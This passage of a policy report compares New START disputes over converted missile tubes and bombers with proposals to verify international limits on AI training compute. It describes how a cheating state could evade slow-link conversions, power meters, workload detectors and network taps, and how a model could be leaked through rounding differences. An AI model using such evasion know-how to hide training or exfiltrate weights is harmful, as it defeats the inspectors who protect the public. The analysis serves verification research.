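The United States could also have conceded the point fairly easily. Counting the four silos would have raised its total to 804, and it could have eliminated four empty Minuteman silos to return to 800. But Russia would still have disputed 97 other items, so the concession would not have ended the argument over the limit.

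### The launch tubes and bombers

Russia said that since 2015 it had been unable to confirm the tube conversions. Podvig reported that in 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement setting out their disagreement but did not complete it, for reasons he did not know. Such a statement might have let both sides meet the February 2018 deadline without either appearing to accept the other's position, much as they had lived with the disagreement over the Minuteman I. But this time compliance with a treaty limit depended on who was right. Russia would have had to tolerate the exclusion of 97 items that it thought should count, and the United States might have worried that the statement would look like an admission.

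The commission was still working in 2017. In April, it revised the rules for radiation detectors. On 24 October, it moved the end of the next reporting period to 5 February 2018, the day the limits took effect, so that each side would report its forces as of that date. The two governments thus agreed on when to report their totals while disagreeing about what one of those totals should include. The Congressional Research Service records that both sides completed their reductions on time.

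Russia's tone was restrained at first. In February 2018, its foreign ministry described the conversion issue as one "of fundamental significance". By April, Vladimir Ermakov, the head of the ministry's arms control department, was saying that extension could be discussed only once the United States had fully returned to "the spirit and the letter of the treaty". The letter to Congress followed in December, and the American offers on the tube closures and the bombers did not resolve the dispute.

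In May 2021, three months after agreeing to extend the treaty, Russia published both sides' latest totals but said the United States had reached its total of 800 only partly through real reductions. It attributed the rest to the "unilateral exclusion" of 56 tubes and 41 bombers (Mccurdy, 2021, *Russia publishes nuclear arms numbers, accuses U.S. of misleading data*). Russia had made much the same points in 2018 and 2019.

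These reservations did not change the count, but they made it harder for the United States to argue that Russia had accepted the conversions by staying silent. They also preserved the complaint for later negotiations. Russia gave up little by making them, since it could repeat them with every set of figures and still use the treaty's inspections and data.

The two sides may have come closer to settling the dispute over the tubes than these statements suggest. The Deep Cuts Commission reports that in June 2023 the United States said the two sides had worked out additional procedures to address Russia's concern, which Russia could use once it returned to full implementation. The B-52Hs needed further discussion. Only the American claim is reported, and the account does not describe the procedures. They do not appear among the BCC's agreements up to 2017, so the two sides must have worked them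 out later or less formally. Russia had suspended the treaty by June 2023 and did not go on to use the procedures.

### When talks fail

A government that can't resolve its complaint in a commission can accuse the other side publicly, as Russia did. It can also link the dispute to something the other side wants, such as an extension of the treaty. If it believes the other side has broken an obligation, it can take countermeasures, which means withholding something it owes under the treaty in order to bring the other side back into compliance. General treaty law also lets a party suspend a treaty over a material breach, meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. New START let either side withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

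Russia suspended New START in February 2023, stopping inspections, data exchanges and most notifications while promising to stay within the treaty's three limits. It continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. According to the Deep Cuts Commission, Vladimir Putin's stated reasons were American support for Ukraine and the need to include British and French nuclear forces in arms control talks, neither of which concerns converted launch tubes or bombers.

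When the treaty expired, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia (2026) gave a broader account. It blamed the "extremely hostile policy" of the Biden administration, problems with implementing certain parts of the treaty, and "illegitimate steps" that it said together amounted to a material breach. It singled out American missile defence. The statement does not mention the conversions, though they could be among the implementation problems or illegitimate steps.

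The conversion complaint therefore probably mattered more to Russia's legal case than to its decision. Exceeding a central limit by 101 launchers and bombers would be a serious violation if Russia's count were right, and a more direct one than sending weapons to Ukraine. But Russia knew about the conversions when it extended the treaty in 2021 and kept exchanging data for another two years, so it is hard to believe that the conversions had become intolerable by 2023. Russia could reply that it had objected throughout.

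The United States told Russia in a diplomatic note on 14 March 2023 that its suspension of New START was legally invalid and that it remained bound by the treaty. The Deep Cuts Commission points out that New START had a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension. A party may still be able to suspend a treaty for material breach even if the text does not mention it, so the missing provision does not settle whether Russia's suspension was valid. Whether a material breach had occurred depended partly on the questions that the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission had failed to resolve.

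According to the *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, the United States proposed an emergency session of the commission in March 2023, and Russia promptly refused. The treaty required at least two sessions a year unless both sides agreed otherwise, so the State Department counted the missing sessions as a separate violation. The United States also withheld data and notifications, which the State Department described as lawful countermeasures. From June, the United States refused to allow Russian inspections on its territory as well, though it said it would return to full implementation if Russia did.

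Each side could give a legal reason for withholding information, but by doing so they made the original dispute harder to settle. Russia had complained for years that it couldn't confirm the conversions, and then gave up its right to inspect them. The American countermeasures put pressure on Russia to return, but they also deprived it of information that might have eased its doubts.

### Who has to prove what

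New START required the owner to make confirmation possible, so the owner should have to produce evidence first. The owner can also do this more easily, because it knows what its workers removed and can show the result, while inspectors would have to guess where to look.

A country that converts a missile tube cannot prove that no one could ever find a way to launch a missile from it. If the other side only had to say that it was unconvinced, the country could never settle the dispute. A fairer rule would require an objecting government to describe how the converted launcher could still work and what evidence would satisfy it. Russia came closer to meeting this standard when it objected to the tubes and named what it hadn't seen than when it objected to the bombers and proposed separate bases.

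The US Senate put much of the burden of proof on Russia when Russian conversions were in doubt. Its 2010 resolution approving New START required the president to certify each year that conversion and elimination procedures had not caused ambiguities that could defeat the treaty's purpose. If he could not, he had to list every Russian procedure that "remains ambiguous or does not achieve the goals" after Russia had demonstrated it, and explain what the United States had done about each one. A procedure could be listed because doubt remained after the demonstration, without proof that the launcher still worked.

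If Russia had applied the same test to the American tubes, it could have listed all 56. The resolution specified what the president had to report to the Senate and did not set the treaty's counting rules, so a listing would not mean that the tubes should have counted. But the Senate evidently regarded lasting doubt about a conversion as a reasonable concern.

When a commission has no judge to settle a dispute, how the item counts in the meantime matters more than which side bears the burden of proof. New START, on the better reading, let the owner stop counting an item after following the procedures. The United States could therefore report a total of 800 for years without persuading Russia, and it had little incentive to offer expensive concessions. START I kept an item in the count until the two sides agreed on a procedure. That rule gives the owner a reason to offer better evidence, but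 it also lets the other side keep the item in the count just by refusing to agree.

New START took a similar approach to new kinds of weapons. If the United States deployed a long-range conventional weapon and Russia claimed the treaty covered it, the United States had to try to resolve the matter in the BCC but could keep the weapon in service during the talks.

A time limit might reduce both problems. For example, a disputed launcher could stay in the count for six months after its conversion, while the owner answered specific objections and offered a demonstration. It would then leave the count unless the other side could still identify a particular way of using it. This would encourage both governments to settle, but someone would have to decide whether a remaining objection was good enough. Letting the objecting government decide would give it a veto, while letting the owner decide would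 mean that an objection could only delay the launcher's removal from the count by six months.

### What a technical panel could add

An independent panel of engineers could make that decision, or at least advise on it. The START I commission could use experts and working groups, but the experts belonged to national delegations. An engineer on the Russian delegation who thought the American conversions were adequate could hardly have said so while the Russian government was objecting to them.

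A panel would be most useful for questions about facts and evidence. It could examine one converted tube, work out what a crew would need to restore it and estimate how long the work would take. It might also find a measurement that inspectors could repeat on other tubes, as the two governments did for the Trident cover in 2005. An estimate of two days would support Russia's case for counting the tube, while one of a year in dry dock would support the American case for leaving it out.

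Engineering cannot settle every dispute over conversion. Unless the treaty sets a time, deciding how long a restoration should take before a tube counts as "incapable" of launching a missile requires interpreting the treaty. Engineers also cannot determine whether a government plans to restore its tubes, or whether another government is objecting to gain leverage elsewhere.

Secrecy would be the largest obstacle. The United States was unwilling to show Russian inspectors how it had disabled its launch tubes, and might be just as reluctant to show engineers from other countries. A panel that studied how to reverse a conversion would also learn a lot about how a working launch system operates. The two governments could limit the panel's membership, keep its evidence on site and publish only its conclusions. But a government would have little reason to accept an unfavourable conclusion without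 seeing the evidence for it.

Choosing the panel's members could also cause trouble. If each government appointed half, the panel might divide the same way as the commission. If the governments had to agree on a neutral chair, either could delay the panel by rejecting every candidate, so the treaty would need to name the members in advance or let an outside body fill vacancies. Even then, the losing government could accuse the chair of bias.

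A binding decision would formally end the deadlock, but a government that strongly disagreed might leave the treaty. The United States and Russia have not been willing to let outsiders decide what counts toward their nuclear limits, and neither seems likely to start with a case it expects to lose. An advisory panel is more realistic. It could not force a government to count a launcher, but it could give other officials and legislators an independent assessment of a dispute they would otherwise know mainly from the two governments' accusations.

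## What it would mean to convert AI computing hardware

Some researchers have proposed treaties that would limit the computing power anyone may use to develop AI. A country that joined one might own more hardware than it could lawfully use for AI development, and might prefer to convert the surplus rather than scrap it. The other parties would then have to decide whether the converted machines, which would still mostly work, had lost the capability that the treaty limits.

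These machines contain AI chips, processors specialised for the huge number of multiplications that AI systems need. Nvidia's H100 is common and often serves as the unit for comparing other chips. A cluster is a set of chips joined by fast links to work on one task, and a data centre houses one or more clusters. Clusters do two main kinds of work. Training builds an AI model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a question. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, while a small group of chips can run a copy of it.

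### What is law and what is only proposed

An international limit on AI computing power is still a proposal. Finke's July workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), treats it as something states might one day agree to. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) does the same and compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals.

Some national rules on AI have legal force. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes laws and initiatives in the European Union, the United States and China under which developers report on their systems and oversight bodies audit them. These rules cover exports, reporting and audits, not the conversion of chips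 that someone already owns.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of AI more capable than humans, has published the most detailed text on what owners would have to do with their chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty led by the United States and China, with articles on destroying chips, switching them off and restricting how they run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet the political will to adopt it.

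### The claim that inspectors would have to verify

New START required a converted tube to be incapable of launching a missile. A working AI chip can always do some training, because any chip can contribute to a large training run given enough time. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and require approval for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. A cluster of 16,000 could reach 10²⁴ in about 17.5 hours if the chips worked together perfectly.

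A claim of compute conversion therefore has to specify an amount of computation and a time. For example, an owner might claim that the chips at a certain site, listed by serial number, can no longer complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two years. Inspectors would have to establish that the owner had altered the chips and that the alteration slowed them enough, and then judge how long the owner would need to undo it. They would also have to consider hardware at other sites, because two clusters that are each too small for a banned training run might be able to complete it together. Bombers don't raise this problem, since a converted bomber can't regain its nuclear role by being combined with another one.

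### Six things an owner could do

Destroying chips would be elimination rather than conversion. Under the draft treaty, broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction. Owners could not destroy chips without supervision, presumably because they might hide some and report them as scrapped. They would also need permission to salvage parts. The draft leaves the methods to an unwritten annex, so it does not yet have a specific standard for destruction like START I's eight-metre hole.

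The loss would last only until the owner got new chips. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about four months, so an owner free to buy replacements could rebuild even a demolished site fairly quickly. Destruction is much more convincing if the treaty also controls the supply of new chips.

An owner could instead take the chips out of their servers and lock them in a room that inspectors seal. Nuclear inspectors already use seals widely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material is not used for weapons, says it has more than 23,000 in place. The chips would be unusable in storage but undamaged, so a treaty would have good reason to keep counting them, as New START did with nuclear bombers in desert storage.

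Switching chips off is simpler still. The draft treaty requires it wherever inspectors can't otherwise be sure what the chips are doing, and inspectors or approved devices would then have to keep confirming that the chips stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point, though power can also be restored from there.

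Designers could also build limits into the chips or their firmware, the basic software that controls a device. A chip might run below a set speed, block the kinds of arithmetic that AI uses, stop working when its licence expires or shut down on a remote command. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which four include a remote "kill-switch", three include licences and two include limits on speed or precision.

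These limits are only as reliable as the chip's security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that a chip that reports its location signs the report with a secret key, so an owner who extracted the key could forge reports. The same would be true of a chip that reported its speed limit. The paper also describes a stronger design, in which a separate secure processor controls the chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. This would resemble START II's steel ring, which nobody could have removed from an SS-18 silo without destroying it. Experts consulted for the UN brief disagreed about whether built-in mechanisms could work between rival states at all. The optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought it impossible.

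The owner might also leave the hardware unchanged and promise to use a training cluster only for inference. The cluster would lose no capability, as would have been true of bombers moved to a conventional role under START II. Inspectors would have to rely on evidence of what the chips were doing. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between the data centre and the outside world.

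The remaining option is to remove or slow the links between chips, which five of the eight proposals include. The table compares all six options. No public source gives tested restoration times, so the last column describes the work restoration would require, not how long it would take.

| Change | Capability lost | What an inspector could observe | What reversal takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying the chips | All of it | The destruction and the remains | New chips, and perhaps a new building |
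| Sealed storage | All of it, while the seals hold | Serial numbers, seals and camera footage | Breaking the seals and reinstalling the chips |
| Verified power-off | All of it, while the power is off | Power use, heat and the disconnected supply | Reconnecting the supply |
| Removing or slowing links | Efficient training across many chips | Cables, switch settings and the volume of traffic | Turning a switch or fitting faster cables |
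| Limits in hardware or firmware | Whatever exceeds the limit | The chip's own reports and signs of tampering | Defeating the chip's security |
| Moving from training to inference | None | Declared work and records of traffic or power use | Loading different software |

### Why slow links hinder training more than inference

In large-scale training, developers often divide the data among many groups of chips, each holding a full copy of the model. At each step, every group calculates proposed changes to the model's parameters, called gradients. The groups then average their gradients so that every copy of the model stays the same. A group therefore has to send and receive a file about as large as the model every few seconds, whereas during inference it only has to receive and send text.

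Scher and Thiergart estimate the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, running on a group of 128 H100s:

- **Training.** The gradients take up two bytes per parameter, or about 810 gigabytes. The group completes a step in 6.2 seconds, so it has to move 810 / 6.2 ≈ 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.
- **Inference.** The group can read about 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At 17 bits per token, that comes to about 85 kilobytes per second.

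Training needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic between groups of chips as serving users does. If the owner slowed the links between groups to a speed between what these two uses need, each group could still serve users but would spend nearly all its time waiting for data if it joined a training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second between groups. Chips within each group would keep their fast links, because large models run more efficiently when many chips share the work.

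Inspectors could check the conversion by examining the cables and switches, installing cameras and returning at random times, without seeing the owner's models, data or code. An owner might accept this more readily than the United States accepted showing Russia what was under its tube closures. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden radio links, since about 500 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a 5G phone connection, could be enough for a group to join a training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a cage that blocks radio signals.

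The limit would also make ordinary work difficult, because loading the Llama model into a group would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let the owner switch to fast links occasionally, for instance once every 48 hours. A cheat could use that window to exchange gradients, but by then each group would have trained alone for about 28,000 steps, and the experiments they review went no further than 500 steps. Inspectors could make such an exchange harder by allowing fast traffic only into the group.

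### How newer training methods narrow the difference

Researchers have looked for ways to train models across sites with poor connections, for reasons unrelated to evading treaties. One method, DiLoCo, lets each group of chips train alone for many steps before it shares its results. In the experiments that Scher and Thiergart review, a model with 150 million parameters performed about as well as with normal training when the groups shared only once every 500 steps. A model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than normal when they shared every 125 steps, and worse still at every 500. Another method compressed gradients by a factor of 117 without loss, though only in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

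They assume that a cheater could get a hundredfold saving from each method and combine them, cutting the traffic needed for training from 131 gigabytes per second to 13.1 megabytes. Training would then need about 150 times as much traffic as inference, instead of 1.5 million times. The proposed limit would still slow training roughly a hundredfold, but another hundredfold saving would remove most of that slowdown.

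This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The models in the sharing experiments were hundreds or thousands of times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and the two savings may not simply multiply. But the experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and better methods may have appeared since. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, with that year's algorithms, training still needed much more bandwidth than inference.

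A cheater could also divide the model instead of the data, with each group holding a few layers and passing intermediate results to the next. This requires much less traffic than sharing gradients, but Scher and Thiergart calculate that a training run under their limit would still process only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Meta's original training run processed about 2.6 million per second.

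Slow links would do less to prevent the kinds of training that consist largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training then makes the successful approaches more likely. A converted cluster could produce the attempts and send them as text to a fast cluster elsewhere, which would update the model and return a new copy the next time the fast links were available. Scher and Thiergart designed their limit for pre-training, the first stage of building a model, and note that agreements may later have to cover other stages.

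The draft treaty would also restrict research into training methods that work outside monitored facilities. This restriction may be necessary, but it means the conversion would remain adequate only as long as nobody found a much better method. START II's ring did not have this weakness, because an SS-18 was too wide to fit through it regardless of any new discovery.

### Where the comparison with launchers holds

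AI hardware, like launchers, is expensive and hard to make in secret. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could watch new chips leave a few factories, much as they could watch for new missiles.

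Large data centres are also hard to hide because they take up a lot of space, use much power and need cooling equipment that shows up in satellite photographs. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s.

Like missiles and bombers, chips are separate objects that an owner can list. The draft treaty would require a register of every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, including serial numbers and the links between chips. A claim to have converted a cluster could then at least refer to identifiable hardware, as a claim about an individual B-52H did.

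### Where it fails

New START limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, had traced 15.7 million of these to their owners but had identified the facilities that held only 15 per cent. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could probably find more. But chips are small enough to carry in a suitcase, and if a country had undeclared clusters elsewhere, converting a declared one might make little difference.

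A chip's appearance also reveals little about its use. Mittelsteadt made an early version of this point about military equipment in *AI Verification* (2021), writing that AI algorithms leave "no obvious visible markers" for an inspector to find. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors can recognise today's AI chips by their memory and specialised circuits. But software determines what a chip does, so the same chip can be used to train a model in the morning and answer questions in the afternoon. An inspector who sees only the chip is in the same position as one who sees a B-52H but doesn't know whether it has its nuclear switch.

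Computing hardware also becomes more capable as software improves. A Trident missile still won't fit in a tube that the navy has narrowed, but better algorithms could let a slow cluster train a model that once needed a fast one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers can already build strong models with a fraction of the computing power their predecessors used. A conversion could therefore become inadequate after inspectors approve it, even if nobody touches the hardware.

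Most compute conversions therefore resemble the B-52H more than a shortened launch tube. The permitted and forbidden uses share nearly all the equipment, which the owner wants to keep working. They differ in something small, such as a setting, a licence or a program, and the owner may have good reasons not to let foreign inspectors examine it closely.

Slow links are closer to a shortened tube, because they impose a physical limit that an inspector can measure without learning secrets. But replacing a cable is far easier than rebuilding a submarine tube. Scher and Thiergart accept that this flexibility would make the agreement "very easy to break" if a government changed its mind. They also suggest developing chips that can only do inference. If such chips proved possible, they would be the closest equivalent of a tube too small for a missile. But factories would have to build in the restriction,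 so an owner would have to replace its existing chips rather than convert them.

### What nuclear verification can teach

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is one of the earlier detailed comparisons between the two fields. Baker imagined a treaty on AI training that relied on mechanisms built into chips, and identified three main obstacles: secrecy, cost and a lack of precedents. Nuclear negotiators had overcome all three. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and covered the warheads on their missiles before letting inspectors stand nearby. Baker's rough calculation put the direct cost of inspecting chips at about the same as that of nuclear inspections, or less. Precedents built up gradually, as the two countries accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

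Baker concluded that verification could become manageable for AI as well, but only after substantial preparation. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. Governments would need to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand quickly once there was political will.

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq checked the nuclear facilities that the government had declared, while a secret weapons programme operated in buildings next to them. Negotiators had not designed the inspections to find undeclared sites. Similarly, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control declared data centres and newly made chips, but expect the search for hidden ones to fail first as dangerous training comes to need less computing power.

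Later work has kept Baker's focus on chips but relies less on mechanisms inside them. Two years later, Baker and colleagues made built-in security only one of six layers of verification. The others are devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure power and other physical signs, protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues warn that owners could probably get around the technical layers until research has advanced much further. The human sources need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

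Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors inside data centres because they know of no significant progress on secure chips since a 2024 estimate that these would take two to five years. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the mechanisms that would best suit a treaty were still mostly speculative or in need of more research in 2026, while those ready for use would do little to verify one.

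Baker's optimism also rests on the lack of known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, but that record concerns matters such as secret weapons programmes and banned missiles and has little to do with conversion. Baker describes Russia's allegations against the United States under the missile treaties as "relatively minor or tenuous". That may be a fair judgment of American compliance, but the two governments argued for years over launch tubes and bombers because they could not agree on what inspectors needed to see. A treaty that let owners keep converted AI chips in service would raise that problem far more often.

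## Checking that converted computing hardware stays converted

Suppose a country declares on 1 January that it has converted a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, each about as fast as an H100, from training to inference. The country has divided the chips into about 780 groups of 128, kept the fast links inside each group, and slowed the links between groups to the speed that Scher and Thiergart suggest. The agreement bans training runs above 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the other parties want to be sure that the country won't run one on this cluster during the year.

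Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from Oxford, that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They also expect satellites and spies to be of limited use, because one state can't reliably learn the details of another's computing unless the other cooperates. Most of the proposed tools therefore require the owner to let inspectors or their instruments into the data centre.

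### The register and the first count

In January the owner lists every chip's serial number, its group and its links. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations, and six would track chips from production. This tracking needs no new technology. Inspectors would follow a new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored building. But chips made before the agreement enter the register only if their owner declares them.

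Inspectors can check the register by sampling it at random instead of reading all 100,000 numbers. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the sample sizes. If inspectors check 300 randomly chosen chips and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the entries are false. To bring that down to 0.1 per cent, they need to check 3,000. These sample sizes barely depend on the size of the cluster, but 1 per cent of this one is 1,000 chips, enough for a useful cluster. A full count at the start, followed by samples, is probably worth doing.

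The inspectors then seal the network switches and cable connections that hold the slow links in place. Cankaya would not rely on seals alone, because a capable state might defeat them. Cankaya also doubts that researchers will solve this problem soon, if ever. Cameras, sensors or guards would also have to record who enters the building and which devices they touch.

Permanent monitoring has a precedent in arms control. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Inspectors at a data centre's gate could similarly look for chips going out and fast switches coming in. They would need the right to open small containers, a right that New START's inspectors lacked.

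### Checking where chips are and what they hold

A location check can run between visits. A computer that the inspectors trust sends a chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the computer times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. This could detect a chip that had been moved to a distant country, but not one moved to the building next door. An owner who had extracted the key could also fake the reply.

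Cankaya proposes a finer check of what a machine holds in its memory. Inspectors load data into a server and then ask for pieces of it at random. A server can read its own memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another machine takes one or two microseconds. If the inspectors fill the entire memory with random data, prompt and correct answers show that it has no room for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes and filling their disks would take hours, and the owner could not use the servers during that time. Nobody has yet shown that a timing probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

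### Accounting for all computing time

The owner also keeps a ledger of what every chip did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use to work out each customer's total:

computation = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40 per cent utilisation in training, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The banned run would then take about 347 million chip-hours, or 40 per cent of the 876 million that the cluster has in a year. The owner could hardly attribute that much time to repairs, and would have to pass most of it off as inference. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would take less than 0.1 per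 cent of the year's chip-hours and would be much easier to hide in the ledger.

Because the owner writes the ledger, inspectors need a measurement of their own. They could measure power, since every operation uses energy, but the owner can change the energy per operation through its choice of data, number format and voltage. The owner could therefore use less energy on its declared work and use the energy saved for hidden work.

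Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this would allow, using measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. One schedule they tested hid work equal to at least 0.41 times capacity. Under the strictest conditions they considered, in which inspectors could re-run the declared work, the upper bound fell to 0.059 times capacity.

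If the same fractions held for the example cluster, and all the hidden work were useful for training, the cluster could complete the banned run in under five months at 0.41 while also doing its declared work. At 0.059, the run would take about 2.7 years. A power meter is therefore a weak check by itself but could be a fairly good one alongside re-computation.

Inspectors can also use a power meter to look for signs of training. In a large training run, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method of finding this pattern. In tests on simulated data, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

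They also tried eight ways of disguising a run. The most effective disguise escaped notice in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a day. In small-scale training, this disguise raised the computation needed by 93 to 267 per cent. The method has not been tested on readings from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms.

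### A test on one chip

Scher and Thiergart also suggested that inspectors record what permitted work looks like on the owner's chips and later investigate anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on a single Nvidia H200. A probe clamped to its power supply recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, ran a small model, trained one or did other computing. Kimpson fitted a detector only to permitted work. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in inference, after a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

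These results are impressive for one chip. But if every chip in the example cluster had a detector that raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The 8.8-hour figure is unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a banned run would involve thousands of chips, but they would need a way to combine the readings, and Kimpson did not test one.

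The recording of permitted work has the same weakness as a New START exhibition, because inspectors compare everything later with it. If the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no extra alarms that might reveal the fault. Inspectors would have to control the recording and periodically test the detector with known training.

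Studies that instead taught software to recognise training have had mixed results. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Two later studies did, and according to Kimpson both reached 97 or 98 per cent accuracy in ordinary conditions, but detection fell as low as 43 per cent against one disguise.

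### Network taps and re-computation

Network taps would give inspectors more detailed evidence. A tap is a device on a cable that copies the data passing through. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a design in which the tap converts each batch of data into a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the data changes. The inspectors receive only the hashes, which don't reveal the data, and the owner keeps the data itself. If the inspectors later ask for the data behind a hash, the owner can't substitute a less incriminating record, because its hash would not match.

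Cankaya describes how a check would work from start to finish:

1. A user's question reaches a group of chips, and an answer leaves. The tap hashes both, along with everything else on the cable.
2. The owner and the inspectors each store the hashes and note when they arrived.
3. Weeks or months later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random.
4. The owner enters the data behind them into isolated computers inside the data centre, with the model and settings it says it used.
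5. Those computers check that the data match the hashes, then re-run the work to see whether the declared model gives the recorded answer.
6. The inspectors learn whether the records passed and, if not, which hashes were suspicious.

Because the inspectors choose which records to check after the records are made, the owner has to keep every record accurate. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the data centre handles.

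Cankaya would put taps around sets of a few hundred chips that run inference, rather than at the edge of the data centre. A tap at the edge could make the results of training harder to take out, but it would not stop the owner from training a model inside. The example cluster's groups of 128 fit this arrangement well. If the owner tried to join them into one training run over the declared cables, the extra traffic would have to pass through the taps, but inspectors would have to find any new cables that bypassed them.

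Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, but not to settle disputes between hostile states. The software simulation in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. The paper reports no hardware test. It estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

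Re-running the work exactly is also difficult. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the software and on how many requests they handle together, so a re-run may not exactly match an accurate record. If inspectors tolerate small differences, the owner can use them to smuggle data out in the answers. In the paper's worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Cankaya argues that logging the settings would make exact re-runs possible, and has built a small proof of concept.

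### How much warning inspectors would get

If the owner of a converted cluster secretly restores its fast links, the cluster still has to complete a training run, whereas a converted bomber regains its nuclear role as soon as technicians finish work on it. The other parties' warning time is therefore the time needed to restore the links and complete the run, minus the time they take to detect the restoration.

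If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and would reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days. Sixteen chips would take nearly 2,500 years. The calculation assumes that every chip runs continuously and that the restored network is fast enough for the chips to do useful work at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Breakdowns would lengthen the run, while newer chips or faster number formats could shorten it.

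The table applies the same rate to other clusters and ceilings. The ceilings of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ come from the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

| Chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 2,480 years | 4,950 years |
| 128 (one group) | 226 days | 6 years | 309 years | 619 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 40 years | 79 years |
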